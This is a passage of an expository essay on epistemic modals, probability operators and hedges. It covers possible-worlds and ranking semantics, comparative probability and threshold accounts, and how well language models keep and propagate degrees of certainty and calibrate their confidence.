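# Degrees of certainty in machine reasoning: modal operators, hedged language and how well language models track them

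## Degrees of certainty in language and in reasoning

People rarely know everything that a decision depends on, so they mark how sure they are of their claims. English has many words for this, such as "must", "probably", "might" and "unlikely". Linguists and philosophers call them epistemic modals, which are words that express how a claim relates to what someone knows. Logicians study what follows from sentences that contain these words. More recently, researchers have begun to test whether language models handle them correctly. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to predict text, and they compose replies one word or word fragment at a time.

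A short piece of reasoning shows how much work these words do:

> If the pump's seal has failed, the water in the tank is contaminated. The seal has probably failed. If the water is contaminated, people who drank it might fall ill.

A careful reader concludes that the water is probably contaminated and that people who drank it might fall ill. If someone copies out the premises and leaves out a word, the reader's conclusions change, and "might fall ill" becomes "will fall ill".

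| Premises as copied | The water is contaminated | People who drank it fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Both words kept | probably | might |
| "Probably" dropped | certainly | might |
| "Might" dropped | probably | probably |
| Both dropped | certainly | certainly |

Removing both words turns a possible illness into a certain one, although every remaining step of the reasoning is sound. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) gives examples from tasks people already give language models. A clinical system may read a note that a treatment "will probably work". A system that sorts legal documents has to distinguish "might have known" from "probably knew", because they carry different weight as evidence.

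### "Must", "might" and possible worlds

A proposition is what a declarative sentence asserts, for instance that the seal has failed. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and each proposition is either true or false at each world. For epistemic modals, the worlds that matter are those that some body of information leaves open, which can be called the live worlds. Logicians write "must" as a box and "might" as a diamond:

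- □p ("it must be that p") is true when p is true at every live world.
- ◇p ("it might be that p") is true when p is true at one live world or more.

Either operator can define the other. "It might be that p" amounts to "it is not the case that it must be that not-p", or ◇p = ¬□¬p, where ¬ stands for "not". Likewise, □p = ¬◇¬p.

Possible worlds are needed because the truth value of p alone does not determine whether □p is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* illustrates this with two true sentences, "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets", of which only the first is necessarily true.

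Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, considers several candidates for whose information fixes the live worlds (the speaker's knowledge, the pooled knowledge of everyone in the conversation, evidence within reach that nobody has yet taken in) and finds no obvious answer. The problem mostly disappears when the premises are explicit. Yalcin asks the reader to suppose that there is no lead on Pluto but that nobody has any evidence either way. Most readers are strongly inclined to say it is not true in this case that there might be lead on Pluto, even though the people in the story cannot rule it out. Yalcin concludes that readers judge the "might" against the information they were asked to take for granted. This helps people who write test questions, since a question with explicit premises supplies its own live worlds.

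An inference is valid when the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a stricter notion, logical validity, which requires the inference to hold whatever the non-logical words mean. "A is to the left of B, so B is to the right of A" is reliable but not logically valid, because it depends on the meanings of "left" and "right". The inference from "the seal might not have failed" to "it is not the case that the seal must have failed" is logically valid, because it depends only on the logical words "might", "must" and "not". The inference from "the leak must be in the seal or the pipe" to "it must be in the seal, or it must be in the pipe" is tempting but invalid, because the leak may be in the seal in some of the possibilities still open and in the pipe in the others.

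### Why "probably" needs more than box and diamond

Take any proposition and any set of live worlds with at least one member. The proposition is true at all of them, at some but not all, or at none. Box and diamond can therefore sort claims into three classes:

- settled true: □p
- open: ◇p and ◇¬p
- settled false: □¬p

Yalcin describes the same split in terms of a state of information, which may accept a claim, reject it or do neither. Combining operators adds no finer grades of certainty, at least in S5, a standard logic of necessity in which every world is possible from every other. There, a string of boxes and diamonds is equivalent to its last operator, so "it is possible that p is necessary" reduces to "p is necessary".

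Before a fair die is rolled, "it will land on six" and "it will land on something other than six" are both possible and neither is certain, so box and diamond cannot distinguish them. But the second is five times as likely as the first, and "probably" applies only to the second. Words that express a degree in this way, such as "probably" and "at least as likely as", are probability operators.

Yalcin's remedy is to replace the bare set of live worlds with a set whose members carry weights. A probability is a number from 0 to 1. Each live world (or group of worlds, where finer differences do not matter) receives one, the numbers add up to 1, and a proposition's probability is the sum over the worlds at which it is true. "Probably p" is then true when the probability of p is above one half, though other theorists rank the worlds instead of weighing them. For the pump, suppose that three kinds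 of world are live:

| Live worlds | Probability |
|---|---|
| Seal failed, water contaminated, people ill | 0.2 |
| Seal failed, water contaminated, nobody ill | 0.5 |
| Seal sound, water clean, nobody ill | 0.3 |

Contamination has a probability of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, which is high enough for "probably", but illness has a probability of 0.2, which is high enough only for "might".

Conditional probability is the probability that one proposition is true, assuming another is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the one assumed: P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). If the probability of contamination is 0.7 and the probability of both contamination and illness is 0.2, the probability of illness given contamination is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29.

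Introductory logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false or B is true. Holliday and colleagues point out that almost no specialist accepts this as an account of ordinary English. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone flips a fair coin. On the textbook reading, "if someone flips it, it lands heads" has a probability of 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, nearly all of it from the cases in which nobody flips the coin. The sensible answer is 0.5, the conditional probability of heads given that someone flips the coin.

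Yalcin warns against defining "might" as "has a probability above zero". When the possible outcomes form a continuum, as with the exact point where an ideally sharp dart lands, each outcome can have probability zero even though one of them will happen. Yalcin's formal system therefore keeps the list of live alternatives separate from their probabilities.

### Hedges

Writers can express uncertainty in many ways besides the operators that logicians study. A hedge is any wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. Hedges include "may" and "possibly", verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", phrases such as "I think", and attributions such as "according to". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) traces the idea of hedging to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that membership of a category is often a matter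 of degree and that hedges make its boundary more or less fuzzy.

Some hedges are likelihood words, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", which people can place roughly on a scale from 0 to 100%. Where they place a word depends on the event it describes. According to studies that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews, people read the same expression as a higher likelihood when the event is common. They also read it as higher when the event's consequences are severe, even if its frequency is held constant.

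A hedge also has a scope, the part of the sentence it qualifies. In "the drug, which may cause nausea, lowers blood pressure", "may" qualifies only the claim about nausea. The strength of a claim doesn't show how good the evidence for it is, a distinction that *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) draws for scientific prose. A writer might have excellent evidence for "the drug may cause nausea", or write "the drug causes nausea" without any evidence.

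### Three questions about a reasoner

One can ask of any reasoner, human or machine:

- Does it keep the levels of certainty distinct, so that "might" and "probably" mean different things to it?
- Does it preserve them when it restates a claim?
- Does it pass them correctly from premises to conclusion? This passing-on is called propagation.

These abilities are worth testing separately. Someone can know that "may cause" is weaker than "causes" and still write "causes" in a summary because it is shorter and reads better. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a radiology report that offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. When asked for a paraphrase, the model Qwen3 (8B) attributed the space to the disease outright. The researchers rightly treat this kind of change as separate from factual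 error, because if the patient does have the disease, the paraphrase is true but still stronger than what the radiologist wrote.

Preserving hedges without understanding them is even easier. A program that copies sentences word for word keeps every hedge, even if it cannot draw any inferences from them.

A reasoner can read each word correctly and still propagate certainty incorrectly. If Ann and Bob each have a 60% chance of coming to dinner, and neither's plans affect the other's, then each will probably come, but the chance that both will come is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A model can also give right answers without reasoning. If the question is whether a conclusion follows, a model that always replies Yes gets every valid inference right, so Hasan and colleagues also include invalid inferences and reversed questions.

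Scores on any of these tests depend on whether the model may work through the problem first. In direct answering, the model replies at once. Holliday and colleagues did this by telling models to answer only "yes" or "no". In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Some models do this only when prompted, while developers train others, known as reasoning models, to do it by default. Holliday and colleagues found that prompting for a chain of thought reduced mistakes, so a poor score under direct answering is weak evidence about what the same model can do in reasoning mode.

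### Uncertainty in the premises and uncertainty about the answer

In the pump example, the uncertainty comes from a "probably" in the premises, so a reasoner can be completely sure that "the water is probably contaminated" is the right conclusion. But when someone asks a model for the year of a treaty and it replies "probably 1648", the doubt is about the model's own answer. A reader who sees only the output may be unable to tell which kind of uncertainty "probably" expresses.

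Language models can also confuse how sure a speaker is with what the models themselves have learned about the subject. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models by asking how likely a named speaker thought something was, given a sentence such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Seven of the ten turned the likelihood words into numbers much as people do, but the numbers shifted with whether the statement was true. The paper also includes headlines that ChatGPT wrote in June 2024 for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". The headline about human activity as the main driver of climate change said that scientists "conclude" it, but the one about early vaccination and autism said that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. One pair of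 headlines from an old model proves little about models in general, but in this case the strength of the wording followed what the model had learned about the subject instead of how sure the scientists were.

The two kinds of uncertainty also have to be scored differently. When the premises are explicit, logic usually determines the correct answer, so each reply is right or wrong. A model's confidence in its own answers has to be judged over many answers, because one wrong answer given with 70% confidence does not show that the 70% was a mistake. Researchers can use either stated or internal confidence. Stated confidence is the degree of certainty the model expresses, in words or as a percentage. Internal confidence is estimated from the model's behaviour, such as the probability it gives to each answer option or how often it repeats the same answer when asked again. Terranova and colleagues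 distinguish both from the confidence a reader perceives in the wording.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines confidence as perfectly calibrated when the probability of a correct answer, given confidence C, is C. For example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct.

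Good calibration alone does not make a model's confidence scores useful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and attaches 70% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint as to which 30 answers are wrong. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) computes it by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and counting the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Ties usually count as half, in which case the model that always gives 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

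Suppose a second model has the opposite problem: it also gets 70 of 100 right, but attaches 99% confidence to each correct answer and 98% to each wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its average confidence is 98.7% while its accuracy is 70%. Researchers can correct this afterwards by mapping the scores onto lower numbers. Such rescaling would not help the model that always gives 70%, because it leaves AUROC unchanged when it keeps the scores in the same order (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026).

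The two kinds of uncertainty combine in a long chain of thought. Each step the model writes becomes a premise for the next, and there may be good reason to doubt some of those steps. The confidence warranted in the final answer therefore also depends on how uncertainty propagates from step to step, even if the original problem contained no words like "probably".

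## Certainty words as a ranking of possible worlds

People who say a leak is probably in the seal rarely have a number in mind, and many could not give one if asked. On the world-ranking account, they don't need one. People use likelihood words to compare claims by the rank of the worlds in which those claims hold, and they can rank worlds just by judging some possibilities to be more normal, or more expected, than others.

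The philosopher Charles Hamblin asked in 1959 whether someone who says "It's probably going to rain" uses the numerical concept of probability even vaguely, and he thought not (quoted in Holliday and Icard, 2013, *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*). The linguist Angelika Kratzer similarly holds that knowing a language does not give anyone the precise quantities scientists use. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) collects further arguments for a comparative account. People compared likelihoods for millennia before anyone calculated with them. They can compare likelihoods directly, and their comparisons appear to be more stable over time than their numerical estimates. A purely comparative theory can also leave two claims unranked when nobody has grounds for ranking them, whereas any two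 numbers have an order.

### From accessible worlds to ranked worlds

In the models that Saul Kripke developed around 1960, an accessibility relation determines which worlds are possible relative to a given world. For epistemic modals, the worlds accessible from a world w are those compatible with what the relevant people know at w. The box and the diamond range over these worlds, and the model does not rank them.

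*The Notional Category of Modality* (Kratzer, 2012) adds a ranking of possible worlds. The modal base is the information that determines which worlds are still possible. The ordering source, which ranks those worlds, is a set of less secure propositions, for instance about the normal course of events. World u ranks at least as high as world v when every ordering-source proposition true at v is also true at u.

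Suppose that a tank is losing water through exactly one of three parts: the seal, the pipe or the valve. The seal is much the oldest part, and the ordering source contains one proposition, "the oldest part is the one that leaks". The seal-world then ranks above the pipe-world and the valve-world, which tie. Kratzer's definitions, slightly simplified by the assumption that some live worlds rank highest, are these:

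- "Must A" is true when A holds at every top-ranked live world.
- "Might A" is true when A holds at one or more of the top-ranked live worlds.
- "A is at least as likely as B" is true when, for every live B-world, some live A-world ranks at least as high.

"A is more likely than B" means that A is at least as likely as B but not the other way round, and "probably A" means that A is more likely than not-A. The philosopher David Lewis proposed the rule for "at least as likely as" in 1973 for comparing possibilities.

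In 2010 Yalcin listed twelve patterns of inference with likelihood words that seem valid and three that seem invalid, and the linguist Daniel Lassiter later suggested a thirteenth valid one. Holliday and Icard confirm that Lewis's rule makes eleven of these thirteen valid. For example, under this rule "probably A and B" implies "probably A", and no claim is both probably true and probably false.

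### The disjunction problem

The three leaks might have probabilities of 0.4 for the seal and 0.3 each for the pipe and the valve. The seal-world ranks above both the pipe-world and the valve-world, so it matches each of them. Lewis's rule therefore makes "the seal" at least as likely as "the pipe or the valve", although the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, because it uses the same 0.4 against each 0.3. Neither of the other worlds ranks as high as the seal-world, so the comparison does not hold in reverse, and "the leak is probably in the seal" counts as true.

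The error grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose Alice holds two of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 998 other people hold one each. If there is one world for each possible winner, the world where Alice wins ranks highest, so the rule makes "Alice will probably win" true, even though her chance is 0.2%.

Yalcin stated the problem as a general pattern: if A is at least as likely as B, and A is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as "B or C". Speakers reject this pattern, but Lewis's rule makes it valid, along with the other two bad patterns on Yalcin's list. Under one of those, any claim at least as likely as its negation is at least as likely as every other claim. A fair coin would then be at least as likely to land heads as to land heads or tails.

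The rule also invalidates two good patterns. If the pipe is a possibility, "the seal or the pipe" should be more likely than "the seal", but Lewis's rule makes them equally likely, because the seal-world ranks at least as high as every world in either set. Yalcin used these failures to argue that likelihood words need a semantics based on probability, which gives the intuitive answer for every pattern on the list.

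The disjunction pattern is hard to separate from the rest of Lewis's rule, because it is one of the axioms in a complete logic for that rule, according to a theorem of Joseph Halpern's that Holliday and Icard report. Kratzer proposed a different rule in 2012, on which A is at least as likely as B unless some world where only B is true outranks every world where only A is true. Lassiter observed that the problem remains when the alternatives exclude each other. No pipe-world or valve-world outranks the seal-world, so the seal still counts as at least as likely as "the pipe or the valve".

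### One partner for each world

Under Holliday and Icard's repair, A is at least as likely as B when each live B-world can be paired with an A-world that ranks at least as high, and no two B-worlds share a partner. The pipe-world and the valve-world must be paired with two different seal-worlds, but there is only one, so the bad conclusion no longer follows.

| Comparison | Lewis's rule | One-to-one rule | Probabilities |
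|---|---|---|---|
| The seal / the pipe | seal more likely | seal more likely | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| The seal / the pipe or the valve | seal more likely | no verdict | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| The seal or the pipe / the seal | equally likely | "seal or pipe" more likely | 0.7 / 0.4 |

When worlds are ranked by probability, the one-to-one rule cannot contradict those probabilities. Each B-world is at most as probable as the A-world it is paired with, and no two B-worlds share a partner, so B's total probability is at most A's.

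In the middle row, the true probabilities favour "the pipe or the valve", but the one-to-one rule does not, because neither of those worlds ranks as high as the seal-world. Holliday and Icard think this is the right result. The same ranking would fit probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, under which the leak is much more likely to be in the seal, so the ranking alone cannot determine the answer. That is a good defence of the rule, but it also means that a plumber who knows the leak is probably not in the seal knows more than this ranking of three worlds can express.

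The one-to-one rule makes all thirteen good patterns valid and none of the three bad ones. Its logic is almost the same as probability's. The main difference is that it allows claims to be incomparable. Yalcin's argument therefore refutes Lewis's rule but doesn't show that likelihood words need numbers. Holliday and Icard leave open whether linguists should adopt their rule.

The rule also needs a restriction. Suppose someone has picked a whole number and all numbers rank equally. Pairing each number n with 2n gives every number its own even partner, so the rule makes "the number is even" at least as likely as "the number is even or odd". To avoid such results, Holliday and Icard exclude models with an infinite sequence of distinct worlds in which each ranks at least as high as the one before. Marushak's *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* replies to them on the infinite case.

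### Counting worlds

When there are finitely many live worlds and all of them tie, the one-to-one rule reduces to counting: A is at least as likely as B when A holds at no fewer worlds. Logicians had studied counting long before. In 1972 Fine, in *In so many possible worlds*, introduced what is now known as graded modal logic, which puts numbers on the box and the diamond. *PSPACE Reasoning for Graded Modal Logics* gives the clauses:

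- ◇ₙp is true when p holds at more than n accessible worlds.
- □ₙp is true when p holds at all accessible worlds except at most n.

With n = 0, these are the ordinary "might" and "must". Larger values of n allow statements such as "p is true at no fewer than 15 accessible worlds", an example from *A Note on the Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem* (Kazakov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2009).

How certain a claim is depends on the total number of worlds as well as the number where it holds. Fifteen worlds out of twenty would make a claim likely, but fifteen out of a million would not. In *Interleaving Logic and Counting*, van Benthem and Icard (2025) study a modal language that compares counts, with formulas meaning "p holds at no fewer accessible worlds than q". To show that this language cannot express Fine's operators, they imagine duplicating every accessible world. This doubles all the counts,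 so comparisons keep their truth values, but "p holds at no more than one accessible world" may change from true to false. The duplication also leaves proportions unchanged.

Dividing the number of worlds at which p holds by the total number of live worlds, which has to be finite, turns the count into a proportion. Van Benthem and Icard note that the valid principles of their basic systems stay the same under this reading. The proportion is a probability that gives every world an equal share, so in the leak example each part gets one third. Recovering 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 requires splitting the possibilities into ten equally likely worlds, four with a leaking seal, three with a leaking pipe and three with a leaking valve. "The pipe or the valve" then holds at six worlds and "the seal" at four, and the one-to-one rule gives the right answer too. But choosing those ten worlds requires already knowing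 the probabilities, or at least judging that the ten are equally likely.

Finer division is always possible in principle for plain comparisons. Ibeling and colleagues point out that if any probabilities fit a finite set of these comparisons, then some that are ratios of whole numbers also fit, and enough equal worlds can reproduce those. Comparisons between conditional probabilities, however, can require irrational probabilities, which no finite number of equal worlds can produce. Suppose that "A and B" is exactly as likely as its negation, and that A given B is exactly as likely as B. Then P(A and B) = 1/2 and P(A and B) = P(B)², so P(B) = 1/√2.

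### When comparisons fit a probability

One can also do without a ranking of worlds and take comparisons between propositions as basic. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who regarded comparative judgments as more fundamental than numerical ones, set out conditions that such comparisons should meet:

- Any two claims are comparable, and if A is at least as likely as B, and B as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
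- Every claim is at least as likely as a contradiction, and a contradiction is not as likely as a tautology.
- A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A but not B" is at least as likely as "B but not A".

The last condition, qualitative additivity, lets people ignore whatever two claims have in common. Holliday and Icard illustrate it with the World Cup. To compare "Brazil or Qatar will win" with "the U.S. or Qatar will win", people only need to compare Brazil with the U.S. In a preliminary online study they mention, every participant accepted the equivalence.

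De Finetti conjectured that any ordering that meets these conditions matches some probability, meaning that A is at least as likely as B in the ordering exactly when P(A) ≥ P(B). In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five worlds, a to e. Its core consists of four comparisons, here written as inequalities between the probabilities of the worlds:

- d > a + c
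- b + c > a + d
- a + e > c + d
- a + c + d > b + e

A probability assignment can match any one of these four comparisons, but not all four together. The left-hand sides add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e, and so do the right-hand sides, so an assignment that matched all four would make this sum greater than itself. The comparisons nevertheless belong to an ordering that meets all of de Finetti's conditions. No such example exists with fewer than five worlds.

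Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also identified the missing condition, which the logician Dana Scott restated in 1964. It concerns two lists of n claims, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ, where every world makes the same number of claims true on each list. If Aᵢ is at least as likely as Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n−1, then Bₙ must be at least as likely as Aₙ. Any finite ordering that satisfies this condition for every n, along with the basic requirements above, matches a probability. The proof treats each comparison as a linear inequality. These inequalities have a solution unless some of them combine into a contradiction, and any such combination violates the condition for some n.

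Holliday and Icard translate the four comparisons, which are incompatible with probability, into claims about which of Argentina, Brazil, China, Denmark and England will win the World Cup, and they doubt that English speakers would notice any inconsistency. They tentatively conclude that intuitions about what follows from what cannot justify the step from de Finetti's conditions to full probability. This seems right about English, but a forecaster has a reason to reject the combination, because long-run frequencies are additive and no set of them could satisfy all four comparisons. The one-to-one rule also excludes the combination, because Scott's condition is valid under that rule for every n.

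Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite list of axioms captures the logic of comparative probability. If the language can add probabilities, a short list is enough, and deciding whether a set of statements is consistent stays in the same complexity class. These results also seem to weaken the claim that comparisons are simpler than numbers.

An ordering that matches a probability seldom determines the exact numbers. For example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the three leaks give the same ordering as 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. Getting unique numbers requires a much larger set of possibilities. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) cites a 1964 result by Villegas that exactly one countably additive probability matches an atomless ordering if the ordering meets de Finetti's conditions and a continuity condition. Atomless means roughly that any claim with some likelihood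 can be divided into less likely parts.

### Is "must" weaker than plain assertion?

In Kripke's models, "the seal must have failed" implies "the seal has failed". Whatever people know is true, so the actual world is always among the worlds compatible with what they know, and "must" means true in all of those worlds. However, many people hear the sentence with "must" as weaker. If someone asks where the keys are, "They must be in the kitchen drawer" inspires less confidence than "They are in the kitchen drawer". *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!* (von Fintel and Gillies, 2010) traces the puzzle to the linguist Lauri Karttunen, who raised it in 1972.

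On Kratzer's definition, "must" covers only the top-ranked live worlds, and the actual world may not be one of them, because things do not always go normally. In the leak example, "the leak must be in the seal" is therefore true even if the leak is actually in the pipe. Lassiter's *The weakness of must* defends the view that "must" is weak in this sense.

Von Fintel and Gillies reply that "must" signals indirect evidence, which people mistake for weakness. Someone looking at pouring rain would not say "It must be raining", but someone who sees wet umbrellas coming in might well say it, even knowing that rain is the only possible explanation. On their definition, "must p" is true only if p holds at every live world, and it is appropriate only if the speaker's direct information does not settle p. Seeing the rain settles whether it is raining. "The umbrellas are wet" and "they are wet only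 if it is raining" do not settle it in this sense, because they imply rain together but neither does so alone.

Three observations support the strong view in von Fintel and Gillies (2021), in *Still going strong*:

- "Must" is natural in a strict deduction. If a ball is in box A, B or C, and it is not in A or B, then it must be in C.
- "It must be raining but perhaps it isn't raining" sounds contradictory.
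- Someone who turns out to be wrong can retreat to "I only said it was probably raining", but not to "I only said it must be raining".

Lassiter answers the deduction example by arguing that "must" is weak, but that speakers use it even when they are certain because no stronger word also signals inference. Lassiter also collected real written examples, including one about an old Mustang whose odometer showed 38,000 miles: "it must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". Von Fintel and Gillies respond that the writer began to consider more possibilities halfway through the sentence. They argue that if someone then asked whether the figure still must be 138,000, the writer would have to withdraw the claim or insist on it.

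Experiments that Guillermo Del Pinal and Brandon Waldon published in 2019 partly support each side. According to von Fintel and Gillies, participants found "only" worse with "must" than with "99.9% certain", as the strong view requires, but also found passages like the one about the Mustang acceptable to a significant degree.

Other accounts explain the indirectness of "must" differently. Goodhue argues in *Must φ is felicitous only if φ is not known* that speakers can properly use "must" only when they don't know the claim to be true. This favours a weak "must" but fits poorly with the ball-in-the-box example. *What 'must' adds* proposes that "must" requires a salient argument for the claim, and that this requirement makes it sound indirect.

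The weak view still has difficulty with strict deductions, but it explains the Mustang remark more easily than the strong view does. The choice between them affects what counts as a faithful restatement. If "must" is strong, shortening "the seal must have failed" to "the seal has failed" loses only the hint that the speaker inferred it. If "must" is weak, the shorter sentence claims more than the speaker did, and a test is wrong to mark the inference from "must p" to p as valid.

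## Certainty words as thresholds on a probability scale

English speakers can say "It is 80% likely that the seal has failed," but a ranking of worlds has no obvious place for the 80%. On the threshold account, defended mainly by Yalcin and Lassiter, a likelihood word means that a claim's probability is above some level, and a phrase such as "80% likely" specifies that level. Hamblin doubted that "probably" involves numerical probability and instead used possibility measures, which give "A or B" the same score as whichever part scores higher. Holliday and Icard report that this theory also makes some bad inferences valid.

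With θ standing for a small probability such as 0.05, the rules are:

- "Probably A" is true when P(A) is above 1/2.
- "Might A" is true when P(A) is above θ.
- "Must A" is true when P(A) is at least 1 − θ.
- "Certainly A" is true when P(A) is 1.

The rule for "must" follows from the rule for "might" if each word can be defined in terms of the other, as box and diamond can. Not everyone who gives "probably" a probabilistic meaning accepts these two rules. Lassiter, following Eric Swanson, adopts a threshold for "might". Yalcin prefers to say that "might A" is true when A holds at some live world, whatever its probability. Del Pinal finds probabilistic accounts of "probably" and "likely" attractive but considers extending them to "must" and "might" controversial.

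### The case for a numerical scale

Much of the evidence is grammatical, and *Probability and implicatures* (Santorio and Romoli, 2017) sets it out. A leak can be very likely, or more likely than another leak, just as a person can be very tall or taller than someone else. Percentages need a scale with both a bottom and a top, which is why a tank can be 60% full but nobody is 60% tall. Since "60% likely" is fine, the scale for "likely" should have two ends, as probability does. "Certain" seems to belong on the same scale, because "it is certain" is a good answer to "how likely is it?"

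Santorio and Romoli argue that "likely" has the same meaning in all these uses: it links a claim to its probability. In "80% likely", the percentage specifies that probability, while "more likely than" compares two probabilities. When "likely" stands alone, the context, rather than the word itself, supplies a threshold that the probability has to exceed. Klecha agrees that "likely" has degrees but argues that its scale has no end points.

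The one-to-one rule handles Yalcin's list of inferences as well as probability does, so the argument for a numerical scale depends largely on phrases like "80% likely". These phrases show that "likely" can combine with such a scale, but they are weaker evidence that everyone who calls rain likely is using one.

Phrases of this kind don't help with "must" and "might", since nobody says "very must" or "80% might". In a passage from *Graded Modality* that Corfield quotes in *Lassiter, Graded Modality*, Lassiter proposes settling the meanings of clearly gradable words first, then using their logical relations to "must" and "might" as evidence about the structure of those two words. For example, if "must A" implies "probably A", a theory should explain why.

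### What follows from what

In this table, "if A then B" means B is true at every live world where A is true, so the conditional itself is certain. The counterexamples all use one roll of a fair die.

| Inference | Valid? | Proof or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Must A, so probably A | Yes | P(A) is at least 1 − θ, which is above 1/2 because θ is small |
| Probably A, so might A | Yes | P(A) is above 1/2, so it is above θ |
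| Probably (A and B), so probably A | Yes | A is true wherever "A and B" is, so P(A) ≥ P(A and B) > 1/2 |
| Probably A, so probably (A or B) | Yes | "A or B" is true wherever A is, so P(A or B) ≥ P(A) > 1/2 |
| If A then B; probably A; so probably B | Yes | B is true wherever A is, so P(B) ≥ P(A) > 1/2 |
| If A then B; probably not B; so probably not A | Yes | A is false wherever B is, so P(not A) ≥ P(not B) > 1/2 |
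| Probably A, so it is not probable that not-A | Yes | P(not A) = 1 − P(A), which is below 1/2 |
| Might A, so probably A | No | The die might land on six, but the probability is 1/6 |
| Probably A, so certainly A | No | The die will probably land above one, but the probability is 5/6 |
| Probably A; probably B; so probably (A and B) | No | "At least three" and "at most four" each have probability 4/6, but together they have 2/6 |

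Four of the valid patterns, those with "and", "or" or "if", all hold because a claim that is true whenever another is true must be at least as probable as the other. They would stay valid if "probably" required a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 instead. Hasan and colleagues tested language models on patterns like these.

### Details that change the verdict

If "probably" means a probability of at least 0.5, rather than above 0.5, then "the coin will probably land heads" and "the coin will probably land tails" are both true of a fair coin. The inference from "probably A" to "it is not probable that not-A" therefore fails when the probability of A is exactly 0.5. Hasan and colleagues define "probably" as at least 0.5 but also list that inference as valid, which is inconsistent. English already has the phrase "at least as likely as not" for the weaker condition. "Probably" is more naturally read as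 "more likely than not", which requires a probability above 0.5.

The status of the conditional matters more. Suppose that Ann and Bob may come to dinner, with these probabilities:

| Who comes | Original case | Adjusted case |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Ann only | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the original case, the argument "Probably, if Ann comes then Bob comes; Bob probably won't come; so Ann probably won't come" has true premises and a false conclusion. The textbook conditional ("Ann stays away or Bob comes") and Bob's absence each have a probability of 0.6, but Ann's absence has a probability of only 0.2.

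If we read the conditional as a conditional probability, the first premise narrowly fails in the original case, because 0.4 / 0.8 is exactly 0.5. The adjusted case restores the counterexample, because the probability that Bob comes given that Ann does is 0.45 / 0.8, or about 0.56. Bob's absence has a probability of 0.55, while Ann's has only 0.2. The inference therefore fails on either reading. Hasan and colleagues put a probable conditional into their formal schema for this supposedly valid pattern, but their example question uses a plain "if", so the answer they count as correct is right.

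"Probably" can also appear inside the conditional. Suppose a car park holds 50 vans, 35 of them diesel, and 50 cars, 5 of them diesel, and one vehicle leaves at random. If it is a van, it is probably diesel (35 out of 50). Overall, it is not probable that the vehicle is diesel (40 out of 100). But it doesn't follow that it isn't a van, since the chance of a van is one half. Yalcin (2012), in *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens*, defends a counterexample to the rule "if A then B; not B; so not A" and draws conclusions from it about conditionals and probability operators.

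Even "if A then B; probably A; so probably B" has exceptions when B is itself a conditional. In a case from Neth (2019), in *Chancy Modus Ponens*, three horses are racing:

- Horse A belongs to the red team and has a 55% chance of winning.
- Horse B belongs to the blue team and has a 30% chance.
- Horse C belongs to the red team and has a 15% chance.

A red horse will probably win, since the two red horses, A and C, have a combined chance of 70%. If a red horse wins, then if it isn't A, it is C. But it does not follow that "if A doesn't win, C does" is probable. Without A, the favourite is B, and C's chance is 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. The example works only if the probability of "if X, then Y" is the probability of Y given X. On the textbook reading, "if it isn't A, it is C" means "A or C wins", which is probable, at 0.70.

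Neth proves that the pattern is valid whenever B is information-insensitive, meaning that its truth at a world does not depend on what anyone knows. "The water is contaminated" is information-insensitive, but conditionals are not, and arguably neither are claims with "should". Neth's other example is an investor who is told to put all their retirement savings into a stock if it will rise. The stock will probably rise, but concluding that the investor should probably put everything into it is bad advice.

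The philosopher Sarah Moss accepts every instance of the pattern, provided that all the modal words are interpreted in the same context. Neth notes that Moss could therefore explain the horse race case by a change of context between the premises and the conclusion. Either way, the pattern holds for the simple cases in the table.

### The lottery paradox

Two probable claims can be improbable together, and a larger set of nearly certain claims can be impossible together. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so "this ticket will probably lose" is true of every ticket, but "all the tickets will lose" is certainly false. The first 499 tickets will probably all lose, with a probability of 0.501. For the first 500 the probability is exactly one half, so "probably" no longer applies if it means "more likely than not".

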